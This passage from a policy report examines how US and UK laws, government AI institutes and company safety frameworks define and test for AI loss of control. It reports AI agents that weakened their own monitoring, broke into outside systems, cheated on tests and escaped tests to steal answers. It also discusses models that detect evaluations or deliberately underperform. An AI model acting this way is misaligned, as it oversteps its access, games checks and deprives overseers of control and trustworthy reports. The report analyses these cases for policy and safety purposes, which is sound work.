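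The proposed wording is still an improvement, since it has no casualty or damage figure. It would cover the Hugging Face breach, probably the Medicare breach, and at least some of the Claude break-ins. It would not cover the agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring, because no other organization was involved. A definition meant to give early warning of loss of control should include that case, since an agent that weakens its own monitoring makes every other incident harder to detect. Arnold and Llerena would also require reports of any loss of control, even if it did no harm, and of unexpected dangerous capabilities and security failures.

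Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The law does not require a review of "catastrophic risk", which sets the harm threshold, or "critical safety incident", so any change to those definitions would have to start with the legislature.

Starting January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If developers and officials apply the clauses to other cases as the office did to the Hugging Face breach, the first summary could contain no incidents.

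## What government AI testing bodies are told to test

Officials who receive few incident reports must learn about loss of control in other ways, most directly by testing the models. The United States and the United Kingdom each set up an institute to do this in 2023. Neither is a regulator, and both rely on companies for access to unreleased models.

In 2025 the American and British governments removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes and described the institutes' work mainly in terms of security. The American mandate lists cyber, biological and chemical risks and does not mention loss of control. British ministers listed similar risks, but their institute later expanded its research on loss of control.

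### The American institute before 2025

President Biden's 2023 executive order created the U.S. AI Safety Institute to lead American work on AI safety and trust, including evaluating advanced models, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The institute was part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In an October 2024 memorandum, Biden directed the institute to write guidance on risks to "safety, security, and trustworthiness" from the most powerful general-purpose models. That wording was broad enough to include misuse, accidents and loss of control.

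In practice, the institute was already focusing on national security. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a group of experts from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NIH who would jointly test models for national security risks. The Trump administration kept the group and had expanded it by May 2026.

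The U.S. AI Safety Institute also chose a narrow subject for its guidance. Its *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft from the last month of the Biden administration, offers developers voluntary advice on the risk that someone will deliberately misuse a model. It covers help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and sexual images of children or non-consenting adults. A footnote excludes "accidental AI harms to public safety".

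### How the misuse guidance works

Developers who follow the draft begin by writing "threat profiles". Each profile identifies who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, how the model could help with each task, and what harm would result. The developer then estimates how likely and how bad the harm is, counting only the risk the model adds beyond what people can already do with other tools.

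The tests follow from these profiles. Developers measure whether the model can do the tasks in question and have a "red team" of testers try to get around its safeguards. If too much risk remains, they consider changing or delaying the release.

This procedure doesn't work for loss of control. A developer writing a threat profile for an agent that disables its operators' monitoring software could describe the tasks and the harm, but could not name a person misusing the model. Without a profile, the developer has no reason under the guidance to run a test.

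Evasion of human control appears in the draft only in the definition of covered models, which comes from Biden's order. A model could therefore fall under the guidance because it is good at deceiving its overseers, but the advice for its developer covers only how to stop other people from misusing it. The draft has an appendix on chemical and biological misuse and another on cyber misuse, but none on evasion.

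The institute acknowledged that the draft did not address every important risk, and referred developers to NIST's more general guidance for the rest. Some of the draft's advice, such as testing a model repeatedly during training and leaving a margin of safety for errors in the tests, would also help against loss of control. But a developer could follow the whole draft without checking whether people could still stop the model.

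NIST accepted comments on the draft until March 15, 2025, according to its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. By then President Trump had revoked the order from which the draft took its definition. But NIST had decided to write about misuse under President Biden, while the order was still in force. The order's broad definition, which included evasion of human control, therefore did not guarantee equally broad guidance.

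### "Demonstrable risks"

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the center would reach voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that might threaten national security. These evaluations would "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

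Loss of control is not on the list, but the words "such as" leave room for other risks. The word "demonstrable" may have been the bigger obstacle. In mid-2025 an official could have argued that loss of control was still mostly theoretical. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 made that argument much harder to defend. The center could probably start testing for loss of control now without a change to its mandate.

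The mandate also requires the center to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in AI systems from adversary countries. Detecting a Chinese model that secretly worked against its users would clearly be the center's job. The mandate has no equivalent line for American models, although a general sentence about identifying threats in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad" might cover them.

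The center has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. The mission statement in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* opens the same way as the 2025 version, except that "SI" replaces "AI".

The US center's resources may limit it more than the wording of its mandate does. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Officials hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has run the center on an acting basis since then. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked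 the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will let politics influence the findings, while others think it could bring the center more attention and money.

### The June 2026 order

The administration's next instruction on testing was even narrower. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the government had become interested in oversight mainly because Anthropic's Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws in software. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which mostly concerns the defense of computer systems.

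The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. NIST, which houses the government's AI testing center, has only a consulting role.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model they are building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorize any mandatory license or permit for new models.

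Because the threshold depends only on cyber skill, the order can miss a model that is dangerous in another way. If one company built a model that was excellent at hacking and reliably obeyed its operators, and another built a model that was mediocre at hacking but hid its actions from them, the order would cover only the first. It would also miss a model that could help someone make a pathogen if that model were poor at hacking.

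The order's section on crime has a similar focus. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. The order does not address AI agents that break into computers without anyone intending it.

Cyber tests can still reveal a loss of control, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests did in 2026. Government testers might notice similar behavior, but only if they examine what the model did during the test, because a high score can mean either that it solved the problem or that it escaped and stole the answers.

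### What the administration has not released

The administration said it had met its August 1 deadline for the framework, but it would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported one term, that nothing in the framework restricts open models, which anyone can download, once their developers have released them.

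The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records, and in September the government gave it 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) says these pages revealed the framework only "very partly". That month, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed that the White House had still not published the framework. In November the administration declined to hand over key documents despite its September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

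The order requires the government to measure cyber capabilities, but outsiders can't tell which tests it uses or what score makes a model "covered". They also can't tell whether officials have chosen to add tests the order does not require, such as tests for biology or loss of control.

The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. A published hacking test could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well on it. An article in Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a simple measure, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. The government could also publish a list of the dangers it tests for, which would reveal very little.

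The scope of testing matters more if companies can't really refuse it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. If that is right, companies have a strong reason to spend their time before a release on the dangers that officials measure, and the order names only one such danger.

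In September, after reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control, President Trump asked the leading companies to carry out "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. According to the AP, his administration has not explained how it will monitor whether they do.

### The British institute's change of name

The UK launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. According to the technology news site eWeek, the institute's stated goal was to "explore all the risks", from social harms such as bias to the extreme case of humanity losing control of AI.

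Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the risks the institute would work on. All of these involve people misusing AI. Kyle (2025) gave the same examples ten days later in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office.

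The government expressly ruled out only bias and freedom of speech. eWeek called this a significant departure from the original mandate. Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change" and that it had never focused on those topics, which other parts of his department handled. Both accounts are partly right, because the goal published in 2023 included social harms, but the staff may have spent little time on them.

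The announcement left out loss of control and gave the impression that the institute had been told to work on misuse. But Kyle raised loss of control in a written statement to Parliament on the same day as his letter. The statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), cites a warning from the International AI Safety Report that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. Kyle wrote that the country could not afford to ignore these risks and that the institute would be "critical to this mission".

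The AI Security Institute's current mission statement is broader than either text. The institute's task is to give governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI" and to develop and test ways of reducing them. The institute has also moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister.

| Document | Dangers it names | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked) | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of control | Named |
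| US draft guidance, January 2025 | Deliberate misuse only | Only in the definition of covered models |
| US center's mandate, June 2025 | "Demonstrable risks, such as" cyber, biological and chemical | Not named |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Advanced cyber capabilities | Not named |
| UK announcement, February 14, 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse | Not named |
| UK statement to Parliament, February 24, 2025 | The same, plus risks from "the models themselves" | Included in general terms |

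### What the two institutes published

The American center's public work can be counted only in part. In August 2026 Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. It has continued to publish some work on methods, however, and NIST and the trade press describe eight projects from 2025 and 2026:

- With the British institute, the center looked for security flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and both companies made improvements as a result, according to NIST.
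- The company Scale AI released DualChem, a test of the risks from AI in chemistry and the first to come out of its partnership with the center, as reported in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).
- In November 2026 the center asked for comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", which usually means how much a model improves what a person can do. The draft is the subject of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).
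- The other five, from a list of recent work by NIST, are a paper on the statistics of AI evaluations, a paper on monitoring AI after its release, a list of good testing practices from an international network, an agreement to support evaluations for federal purchasing, and an initiative on AI agents.

One of the eight is about security, one about chemistry, and one about help to human users in general. None is mainly about whether a model acts on its own against its developer's wishes or deceives its overseers. The initiative on agents comes closest, but its goal is for agents to work securely for their users and be compatible with one another.

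The list leaves out the center's 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and a blog post from late that year in which the center's researchers described AI agents that cheated on tests. Cheating is close to deception, so the center's staff have not ignored deception.

The center's mandate doesn't mention loss of control, but that may not be why the center publishes little on it. The mandate does mention biology, and none of the eight projects is specifically about biology either. A small budget, frequent changes of leadership and the halt in publishing could explain both gaps. The center may also have done unreleased work on either subject.

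The British institute has published more directly on autonomy. In April 2025, two months after changing its name, it released RepliBench, which tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers without permission, such as obtaining money and computing power. Its researchers must have started this work before the name changed, so it is weak evidence of the new name's effect. The funding decisions the institute made later, under the new name, are better evidence.

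### Grants for work outside the official lists

In July 2025 the British institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside research on making AI systems act as people intend and keeping them under human control. Its backers included Canada's AI safety institute, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. By February 2026 the fund had grown to about £27 million, partly through a contribution from OpenAI, and had awarded grants to about 60 projects.

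The British institute had therefore started a large new program on loss of control, even though it had "security" in its name and the announcement of that name had left this danger out. This is fairly strong evidence that a security label does not have to exclude work on loss of control. It doesn't show that labels have no effect, because the institute already employed people who worked on the problem, a minister had endorsed that work in Parliament, and its budget was about eight times as large as the American center's. The same label might have done more damage at an institute with less money.

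Private donors in the United States have paid for some of the research missing from the center's mandate. In February 2025, the foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, announced that it expected to spend about $40 million on technical AI safety research over the following months, four times the center's annual budget. It made this decision four months before Lutnick announced the new mandate, so it was not replacing lost government work.

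Grants can't replace everything a government tester does. A university team with a grant can develop a better test for deception, but it usually has to try the test on models that are already public. The American center has agreements with developers, and under the June order federal agencies can examine a covered model before its release. If those agencies look only at hacking, funding another team will not get the same model tested for loss of control in time to affect the release.

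## What AI companies test, and whether the law is the reason

AI companies run most of the tests on their own models, and they started before any law required it. Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe AI risks, according to Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53*. The EU code followed in July 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

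Newer versions of the policies differ from older ones, as they should if these two texts changed what companies test. But the differences are mostly in what companies write down. There is much less evidence that a legal definition led a company to start a new kind of test.

### Which dangers each company tracks

A company's safety framework lists dangers, sets thresholds for them, and describes what the company will do when a model reaches one. OpenAI has two frameworks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out its own policy, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it complies with AI laws. The table compares them with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, and the framework of Elon Musk's company xAI as described in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment*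 (2025).

| Framework | Version | Weapons and cyberattacks | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, own policy | 2, April 15, 2025 | Thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for hacking | Threshold for AI self-improvement; other routes only studied |
| OpenAI, legal document | Undated | Three tiers each for weapons and hacking | Three tiers, "exploratory" except for self-improvement |
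| Anthropic, own policy | 3.4, July 8, 2026 | Two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, none for hacking | Thresholds for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and for automated research |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1, April 17, 2026 | "Critical" levels for weapons and hacking | "Critical" levels for automated AI research; a lower "tracked" level for stealth |
| Meta | 2, April 2026 | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for hacking | Thresholds for losing the ability to test or monitor a model; other routes under study |
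| xAI | August 20, 2025 | Filters against biological and chemical weapons | Safeguards not tied to the framework's threshold |

Microsoft and Amazon have policies too. They are among the 12 companies covered in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which finds that most policies set capability thresholds. The Future of Life Institute found no public framework from three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

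OpenAI separates dangers it tracks from dangers it only researches. To be tracked, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Meta uses nearly the same conditions and requires at least one scenario it can simulate.

The legal definitions don't require that a risk be measurable. California's law covers evasion of control whether or not anyone has a good test for it. A company that tracks only the risks it can measure will tend to leave much of the risk of losing control in the research category. In April 2025, OpenAI put a model's ability to copy itself or undermine its safeguards in that category.

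### What a threshold commits a company to

OpenAI's legal document prohibits releasing a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. Google DeepMind requires an internal body to accept the remaining risk before release. Each company decides for itself what is acceptable. When Google DeepMind assesses misuse, it can also consider whether a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, because its own release would then add little risk.

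Anthropic has loosened its commitments. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. The reason it gave was that if one developer paused and its competitors did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

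Anthropic still promises to delay a model in some cases, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. GovAI thought being honest about such limits was better than keeping commitments the company would not follow, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Meta's wording also became softer. In its earlier policy, archived by AGORA as *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, Meta promised to stop developing a model if it could not reduce a critical risk. The new version allows development only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which leaves more to the company's judgment.

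Both changes came within four months of SB 53 taking effect. The law makes companies follow the frameworks they publish under it, but they can still weaken their voluntary promises. Companies may have a reason to keep their most ambitious promises out of those frameworks, because violating a framework can lead to fines. OpenAI and Anthropic give other reasons for keeping separate legal and voluntary documents, such as wanting to use their own definitions of catastrophic risk.

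### Which categories came before the law

Three of the five companies in the table covered some form of loss of control before the EU code existed. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a threshold for models that could replicate and adapt on their own. In October 2024 the company downgraded this to a "checkpoint" that prompted more testing, and added a threshold for automated AI research.

AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) lists autonomy as one of the framework's domains. According to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), the February 2025 version covered deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to cooperate while pursuing other aims. OpenAI's April 2025 policy tracked self-improvement.

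*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had also reached consensus on three areas: weapons, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behavior. Newsom signed SB 53 a few days after the paper came out, so the law can't explain why the group chose those areas.

Meta is the main exception. When it announced its new framework in April 2026, it described the section on loss of control as new. California's SB 53 had taken effect three months earlier. That law is a more likely influence than the EU code, which Meta had refused to sign because of legal uncertainties, according to PPC Land.

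The framework shows some signs of that influence. Meta says it will give "relevant authorities" summaries of the risks of using models internally, as California requires. Its whistleblower policy covers any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk, which closely matches Anthropic's summary of the protections in SB 53.

But Meta attributes its choice of loss-of-control outcomes to "internal research and threat modeling", and it does not use California's definition. Meta counts a loss of control only if people cannot feasibly regain control, whereas California's law refers to "evading" control. By April 2026, Meta's main rivals already covered loss of control, and Meta was trying to build more capable models. The law may have made Meta add this category sooner, but the company could easily have added it without the law.

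It is harder to tell whether the law prompted Google DeepMind's changes. Version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, already covered misalignment, but only in an exploratory section. In April 2026 the company replaced that section with a "tracked" level for models that can circumvent basic oversight and understand enough about their situation to undermine human control. Once a model reaches this level, Google must periodically assess the risk from misalignment, including from high-risk uses inside the company.

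Google does not cite a law as the reason. But its framework refers to models' "capabilities, propensities, and affordances", and the same three terms appear in the EU code's instructions for identifying risks, as summarized in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). The company probably had the code in mind when it wrote the procedure, although researchers use these words too. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the update as an improvement but notes that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited outside accountability.

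### Manipulation as a better test

Harmful manipulation is a better test of the EU code's influence than loss of control, which is a poor test because most of these companies had already included it. The code names harmful manipulation but the American state laws do not, and the companies disagreed about whether it belonged in their frameworks.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own policy in April 2025, three months before the EU published its final code. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts disagreed about the changes, with some praising the clearer risk categories. OpenAI's later legal document includes harmful manipulation, and the code is the obvious reason.

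But OpenAI says it is only beginning to work out how to assess the danger of manipulation. It estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, hacking and loss of control, but not from manipulation. It also argues that monitoring models after release may work better than testing them before. The code therefore led OpenAI to cover manipulation in its documents again, but did not clearly lead to a new test.

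Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, two months after the code came out. It told Axios that it had developed new evaluations, including studies with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). This is better evidence of actual testing, but such studies take time to design and run, so Google may well have begun them before the code was final.

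Meta, which refused to sign the code, has no category for manipulation in its new framework. Anthropic said it intended to sign, but its voluntary policy has no threshold for manipulation either. With so few companies to compare, that one exception is enough to make the link between signing the code and covering manipulation unconvincing.

### Documents written to comply with the law

OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a document because of the law. OpenAI describes its document as "focused on specific regulatory obligations", and the document mentions both SB 53 and the EU code.

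The first part of its definition of loss of control, about being unable to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", follows the EU code. The rest, about models evading controls and committing crimes without supervision, follows California's law.

OpenAI copied the harm threshold less carefully. Its definition mentions "greater than 50 fatalities" but leaves out serious injuries, which also count under SB 53. An accident that killed 40 people and seriously injured 30 would meet California's threshold but not OpenAI's figure. This may not matter in practice, because OpenAI gives the figure as one example of severe harm.

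On December 19, 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to outline its plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The company's legal framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and sabotage or loss of control by AI. Its voluntary policy covers different dangers, as it sets no threshold for cyberattacks.

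A footnote in Anthropic's voluntary policy explains part of the difference. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, and Anthropic deals with legal definitions in separate documents. A cyberattack that caused $1 billion in damage could meet California's definition but fall far short of Anthropic's.

This doesn't show that California's law caused Anthropic to start testing for hacking. Anthropic says much of its legal framework reflects "an evolution of practices we've followed for years". The law added a duty to describe those practices and made it harder to abandon them quietly.

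### Influence from companies to legislators

Legislators also borrowed from the companies' existing practices. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill's requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed, such as publishing safety frameworks.

Anthropic has since tried to get more of its own categories into law. In June 2026, it proposed that Congress require developers to test for four dangers (Anthropic, 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists them as biological weapons, large-scale discovery of software flaws, loss of control, and AI that automates its own research and development.

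The last of these had been a threshold in Anthropic's policy since October 2024, but none of the three state laws lists it as a separate route to catastrophe. If Congress had adopted the proposal, a company's internal category would have become a legal one. Press accounts of the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October mention only the first three.

When a legislature copies the dangers that companies already test for, the law and the tests will match even if the law has no effect. This makes timing weaker evidence that the law caused the testing. The legislature and the companies may also have drawn on the same outside research. OpenAI, for example, credits METR with first proposing the kind of policy that Anthropic adopted.

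### Why hacking and biology are easier to score

Ease of measurement explains much of the pattern in the table, and Meta's cyber tests are the clearest examples. Meta first gives a model "capture the flag" challenges, in which it must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A computer can mark thousands of attempts because it only has to check whether the model returned the right text.

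Meta measures the chance that a model succeeds at least once in ten tries. If the result is below 75 percent in every category of simple challenge, Meta rates the cyber risk as moderate or lower. The threshold is stricter than it sounds, because a model that solves a challenge 13 percent of the time has about a 75 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten independent tries.

A model that reaches 75 percent in any category gets a provisional "high" rating, and Meta will not deploy it as planned without first running harder tests. In one example, the rating is confirmed if the model breaks into a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off standard alarms.

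Biological tests are less direct because it would be unethical to build a real weapon with a model's help to see whether it works. Companies instead compare the model's answers with those of experts, or measure how often it refuses dangerous requests. Meta gives an example of a standard for models above its moderate risk level that is easy to check but not very demanding. At least 80 percent of the model's responses on a biological test must be safe, or at least 40 percent when testers use typical methods of getting around safeguards.

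Loss of control is harder to score because testers need to know what a model *will* do as well as what it *can* do. A model that finds a flaw in its monitoring software has shown a skill, but whether it would use that skill during ordinary work may depend on details that the test leaves out.

Tests of reasonable size can also miss rare behavior. If a model disabled its monitoring in one task out of 10,000, a tester who watched it do 1,000 tasks would have about a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the company then gave the model a million similar tasks, the company could expect about 100 cases.

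More testing would not solve this if the model could detect the tests. One loss-of-control scenario in Meta's framework is a model that recognizes an evaluation and behaves well only until it ends. A model could similarly hide its ability on a biology test by deliberately giving poor answers, but a model that finds the hidden text in a hacking challenge must have the skill to find it.

A model reaches OpenAI's highest tier for loss of control when monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control". OpenAI can't confirm that a model has reached this tier just by looking for evasion, because such a model could avoid being caught. The company would have to rely on other evidence, such as how well a less capable model hides its actions.

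Companies have set some of their firmest loss-of-control thresholds on automated AI research, where they can use records of their own progress. Anthropic's threshold applies if AI could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress. The company has revised even this threshold more than once and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

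Automated research is also only one way a company could lose control of AI. The OpenAI agent that entered an Australian government portal did not need the ability to speed up AI research. A company that focused on this threshold could miss less capable agents that were already exceeding the limits set for them.

### The benchmark study

Another kind of test is the public benchmark, a standard set of questions for comparing models. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined how well these benchmarks cover the capabilities and tendencies that the EU code tells companies to consider.

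The researchers reviewed documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to find commonly used benchmarks. They chose five and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, for a total of 194,955 questions. Human experts labeled a sample of 597 questions according to the code's 13 capabilities and nine behavioral tendencies. The researchers compared three AI models with the experts and used the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the full set.

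On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the model scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies. That is good enough to show the large differences they found, which included:

- 104,640 questions about a model's tendency to make things up
- 56,249 about discriminatory bias
- 31 about offensive hacking
- 17 about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats
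- 5 about autonomy
- none about evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research

When the researchers grouped these labels under the code's four main risks, 844 questions, or 0.4 percent of the total, related to loss of control. Of these, 813 were about misalignment with human intent, and most of those tested knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. The 0.4 percent figure therefore overstates the coverage, because a model could answer all the ethical theory questions correctly and still refuse to shut down.

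The choice of benchmarks explains much of the result. Most of the questions came from a large collection of academic and professional exams and from a test of social bias, neither of which was designed to detect loss of control. The researchers found in their survey that OpenAI and Anthropic used tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, but the final six benchmarks did not include those tests. The count of 17 questions is therefore weak evidence of how thoroughly companies test for biological weapons.

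Prandi and colleagues were right that these public benchmarks are not enough to show compliance with the code. But they went too far in suggesting that no established methods existed for detecting self-replication, because the British institute had released RepliBench, which tests for it, four months before their paper came out.

The company frameworks of 2026 also describe tests that can't be reduced to a set of questions, such as checking whether a model can interfere with its monitors. A fair update to the study would include these tests of AI agents and weigh them differently, since researchers may learn more about loss of control from one realistic week-long task than from thousands of multiple-choice questions.

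### What would show that a definition changed testing

The best evidence that a law led to testing would be a company that began testing for a danger soon after the law named it, while similar companies outside the law did not. Dates alone are not enough, because companies can prepare for a law before it takes effect, and they often copy one another. Internal records would help a lot. An email approving a new test "for EU compliance" would be stronger evidence than any comparison of published frameworks.

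Without such records, researchers could use system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models. For each card since 2023, they could count the tests for each danger and record how much space they received. They could also note whether the company set a pass mark in advance and whether outsiders ran any tests. If signing the EU code led companies to test for manipulation, those tests should increase faster at signatories than at Meta.

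Page counts could be misleading, since a long discussion of loss of control might contain no test with a clear result. Stronger evidence would be a company delaying a model or changing its safeguards because of a test it added after a law named the danger.

What companies do after a government revokes a definition can also help show whether the law drives their work. Google DeepMind published its framework covering deceptive alignment two weeks after President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order, whose definition had named evasion of human control. Anthropic added new thresholds in March, and OpenAI published its revised policy in April. The companies had other reasons to continue, including their promises at Seoul and the approaching EU rules, but they did not need the American definition to keep working on loss of control.

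## How far the biosecurity lessons carry over to AI rules

The United States has about two decades more experience defining dangerous biology than defining dangerous AI, and several authors have tried to apply that experience to AI. The comparison is weakest for the government's two main tools in biology, lists of pathogens and conditions on grants. The comparison works better for problems of wording, because vague terms and badly drawn boundaries cause much the same trouble in both fields.

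### Why lists suit pathogens better than models

A laboratory either has anthrax bacteria or it doesn't, but the dangers of a general-purpose AI model depend on how it is used. The same model can be harmless when it answers questions in a chat window and dangerous when a company lets it run code, spend money and log in to other computers. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, point out that software that lets a model plan and use outside tools can make it more capable than it is alone. Such software can also get the model to give help it would otherwise refuse.

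In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend testing what a model can do instead of how it handles a list of named pathogens. They concede that a list is clear and easy to follow. But a list can't account for new technology, and it may make people feel safer than they are. For example, a test of whether a model can design viruses that escape immunity would also apply to a virus that nobody had listed.

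A law could instead list the settings in which a model works. Stix and colleagues suggest managing loss of control through a system's setting, the tools it can use, and its permissions. Their examples of high-stakes settings include critical infrastructure, the military and AI research itself. An inspector could check whether a model runs part of a power grid almost as easily as they could check whether a freezer contains anthrax. But the list would miss an agent that starts in a low-stakes setting and then breaks into another organization's systems.

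AI regulators also have less need for a list. The list of 15 agents kept NIH's search for dual use research of concern (DURC) manageable. METR's comparison of frontier safety policies covered just 12 companies, so a government could examine every new frontier model without first deciding which ones look dangerous, though it could not examine every experiment those companies run.

### Grants and private money

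Grant conditions suited biology because much of the risky research took place at public institutions. In *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, a 2024 survey, 89 of 209 respondents at public institutions (43 percent) said their workplace conducted dual-use research of concern (DURC), compared with 9 of 49 at for-profit companies (18 percent). These figures are rough because respondents judged for themselves whether the work counted as DURC, and few of them worked at companies.

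By contrast, a threat to withhold grants would have little effect on frontier AI developers. In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) want to apply the DURC framework to language models, but they concede that the developers do not rely heavily on government support.

A government can regulate private research directly, but this usually takes longer than restricting the research it funds. NIH stopped accepting funding applications for dangerous gain-of-function research within days of President Trump's 2025 order. By contrast, *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal analysis, argues that an agency's authority to restrict AI research must come from Congress. It adds that a system of government approvals may raise questions about whether the people affected get a fair procedure (procedural due process).

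Once a law exists, though, it can cover more people than a grant condition can. The horsepox experiment fell outside American policy partly because it was privately funded, while California's SB 53 applies to large AI developers regardless of who funds them. AI rules therefore don't have to repeat the exemption for private funding, one of the biggest gaps in biology oversight.

### What a definition of loss of control could say

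Scientists can measure how deadly a virus is in animals and how easily it spreads among them, but there is no agreed way to measure loss of control over AI. Stix and colleagues have tried to create one. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four existing definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. They rated these 12 on severity (how many people the event would affect, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it would be to interrupt the harm).

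Stix and colleagues put the line between "deviation" and "bounded" loss of control at about $1.4 billion. They started from the $1 billion threshold for a cyberattack on data in a 2011 US government risk assessment and adjusted it for inflation.

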